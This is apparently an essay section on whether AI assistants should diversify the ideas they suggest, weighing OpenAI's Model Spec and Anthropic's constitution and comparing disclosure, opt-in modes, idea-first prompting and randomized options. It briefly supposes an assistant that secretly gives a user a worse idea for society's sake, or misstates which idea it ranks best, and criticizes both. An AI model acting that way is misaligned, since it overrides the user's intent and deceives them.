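OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could justify asking Carla for her own idea first. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and Carla intended to get an idea from the assistant.

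OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, addresses this kind of conflict. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people where they most need its help. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

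In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email they may regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. For Carla, this would mean asking something like "Do you want to try one yourself first?" and offering the pigment idea if she says no.

OpenAI's approach leaves less room for protecting variety at a user's expense. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that gave Carla a worse idea because society needed more variety would be making this sort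 of judgment. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda".

The company could still openly set a default that favors variety. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The new guidance on using past chats and memories might also increase variety as a side effect, because suggestions that fit each person's circumstances should vary more from person to person than generic ones.

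OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Carla's request is one of these difficult cases because neither reply would harm her and a reasonable person could prefer either. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

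Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) addresses homogenization more directly. In discussing pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

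Anthropic does not want Claude to turn every request into a lesson. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code and does not want to learn how to write it. This is a more permissive starting point than ImpactBench's rule for students, and it deals with the paternalism objection by making the person's own considered view the standard. But Claude has to guess that view. Being wary of flattening diversity also does not settle how many marks, if any, Carla should lose for doing so.

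### Telling people and letting them choose

Developers have several options between ignoring the problem and imposing a solution, and the simplest is disclosure. An assistant could tell Carla that it gives different people different ideas, and that it has others if she doesn't like this one. This answers the charge of manipulation. An assistant that ranked pigment first but told Carla, without this disclosure, that a home for bees was its best idea would be lying to her. Thaler and Sunstein propose a similar test, taken from the philosopher John Rawls: an institution should not use a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public.

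But disclosure doesn't remove the influence. People warned about a slanted autocomplete still moved towards the opinion it suggested. Disclosure also doesn't make the policy fairer, because Carla has still lost a mark, even though she can now ask for another idea.

Letting users switch on a mode themselves avoids the charge of paternalism, because they have consented. Sturgeon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched assistants for education, so people who want a tutor can already choose one. But a student who turns on a study mode in September may want to turn it off the night before a deadline. OpenAI's approach to the angry email suggests that the assistant should remind the student of the earlier choice and then let them decide. A student who doubts their own resolve could ask in advance for the mode to be locked on.

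Consent also depends on people knowing what helps them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use AI for writing tasks in which it produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed, some had to do both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. But participants thought considering a changed step was more helpful. If people chose between two study modes by how helpful each one felt, many might choose the less effective one, so the menu should include the evidence on how well each one works.

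An optional varied mode adds little variety unless it is the default. Suppose everyone in the standard mode gets the same idea, everyone in the varied mode gets a unique one, and 20% of people change whatever setting they start with. If the standard mode is the default, 80% of users stay in it, and two users get the same idea 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the varied mode is the default, only 20% use the standard one, and the figure falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Users are equally free to switch in both cases. A varied default avoids the social dilemma because most people don't change it, which is also why some people would consider it manipulative.

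### Asking for an idea first

An assistant that asks for users' ideas before offering its own gives them some practice in forming ideas and keeps those first ideas from converging on its suggestions. But many people want a finished text without having to answer questions.

von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, describe how people reacted to two assistants of this kind. ArtBot discusses works of art and might ask whether a user's interpretation changes on learning that the artist made the work during a revolution. Privy helps people who build AI systems plan for privacy risks. Both required users to write down their own thoughts before giving more help.

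Some participants found the questions engaging or noticed things they hadn't considered. Others were mildly frustrated, and some expected Privy to write an entire privacy review from a short description. People who knew the subject well occasionally found the questions condescending. Von Davier and colleagues suggest letting users customize the questions or adapting them to users' expertise. The tests were small, with 13 people for ArtBot and 12 for the AI version of Privy, so they show what kinds of complaints to expect but not how common those complaints are.

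A "skip" button would answer most of the paternalism objection. It would also weaken the protection, since the people most inclined to copy the assistant's idea may be the most likely to press it. That is probably acceptable when the aim is the user's own good, but it is a more serious problem when the aim is variety, because everyone who skips may get the same suggestion.

### Showing different people different options

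Offering several ideas lets Carla, rather than the developer, decide which is best for her. But if everyone sees the same three ideas and agrees on which is best, they will all choose the same one. Suppose the assistant instead has twelve acceptable ideas and shows each user three at random. Even if everyone ranks the twelve the same way and picks the best of the three they see, two users will choose the same idea only about 16% of the time.

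Here too, users give something up for the variety, because each has only a one-in-four chance of seeing the best of the twelve ideas. But everyone faces the same odds, which answers Carla's complaint that she lost a mark and Ines didn't. If the assistant also says that it has more ideas, anyone who wants to see all twelve can ask. This works only for tasks with several good answers, so an assistant shouldn't use it for questions such as how much paracetamol to take.

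### Publishing scores and letting organizations decide

A developer or an outside evaluator could also publish a score for how an assistant affects people's thinking without training the model on it. This partly answers the objection that developers would impose their own standard, because buyers could decide how much the score matters. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues propose labels for AI systems, like the nutrition labels on food, that link to the underlying metrics and transcripts. They note that developers currently document their own models, without a common standard for effects on people.

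An AI evaluation could work like a nutrition label, which lists the grams of sugar and lets shoppers decide whether that is too much. It could report a figure such as how often an assistant wrote a student's whole essay, without giving a grade for good thinking. The figure also needs a clear definition. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which 21.7% didn't define what they claimed to measure.

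A label can't solve the social dilemma for individual users. If Carla reads that one assistant gives more varied ideas but slightly worse ones, she still has no reason to choose it. An organization that collects ideas from many people does, because it bears the loss when those ideas are alike. A toy company that pays for a hundred proposals loses money if they all describe the same castle. The company can compare labels, or tell its staff to write down an idea before opening the assistant and compensate them for the extra effort.

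Dong and Yakura recommend such measures, including rules that leave the first ideas to people and rewards for originality over efficiency. Employers can't set these rules for public debate or people's spare time, so the developer's default matters more there.

In their experiment, non-native speakers who worked in their own language and used AI only to refine their metaphors were the only AI-assisted group with both higher ratings and more varied metaphors than unaided non-native speakers. But only about a third of the non-native speakers in the refinement condition chose to work in their own language, and they may have differed from the rest to begin with. Assigning the language at random would show whether it caused the better results.
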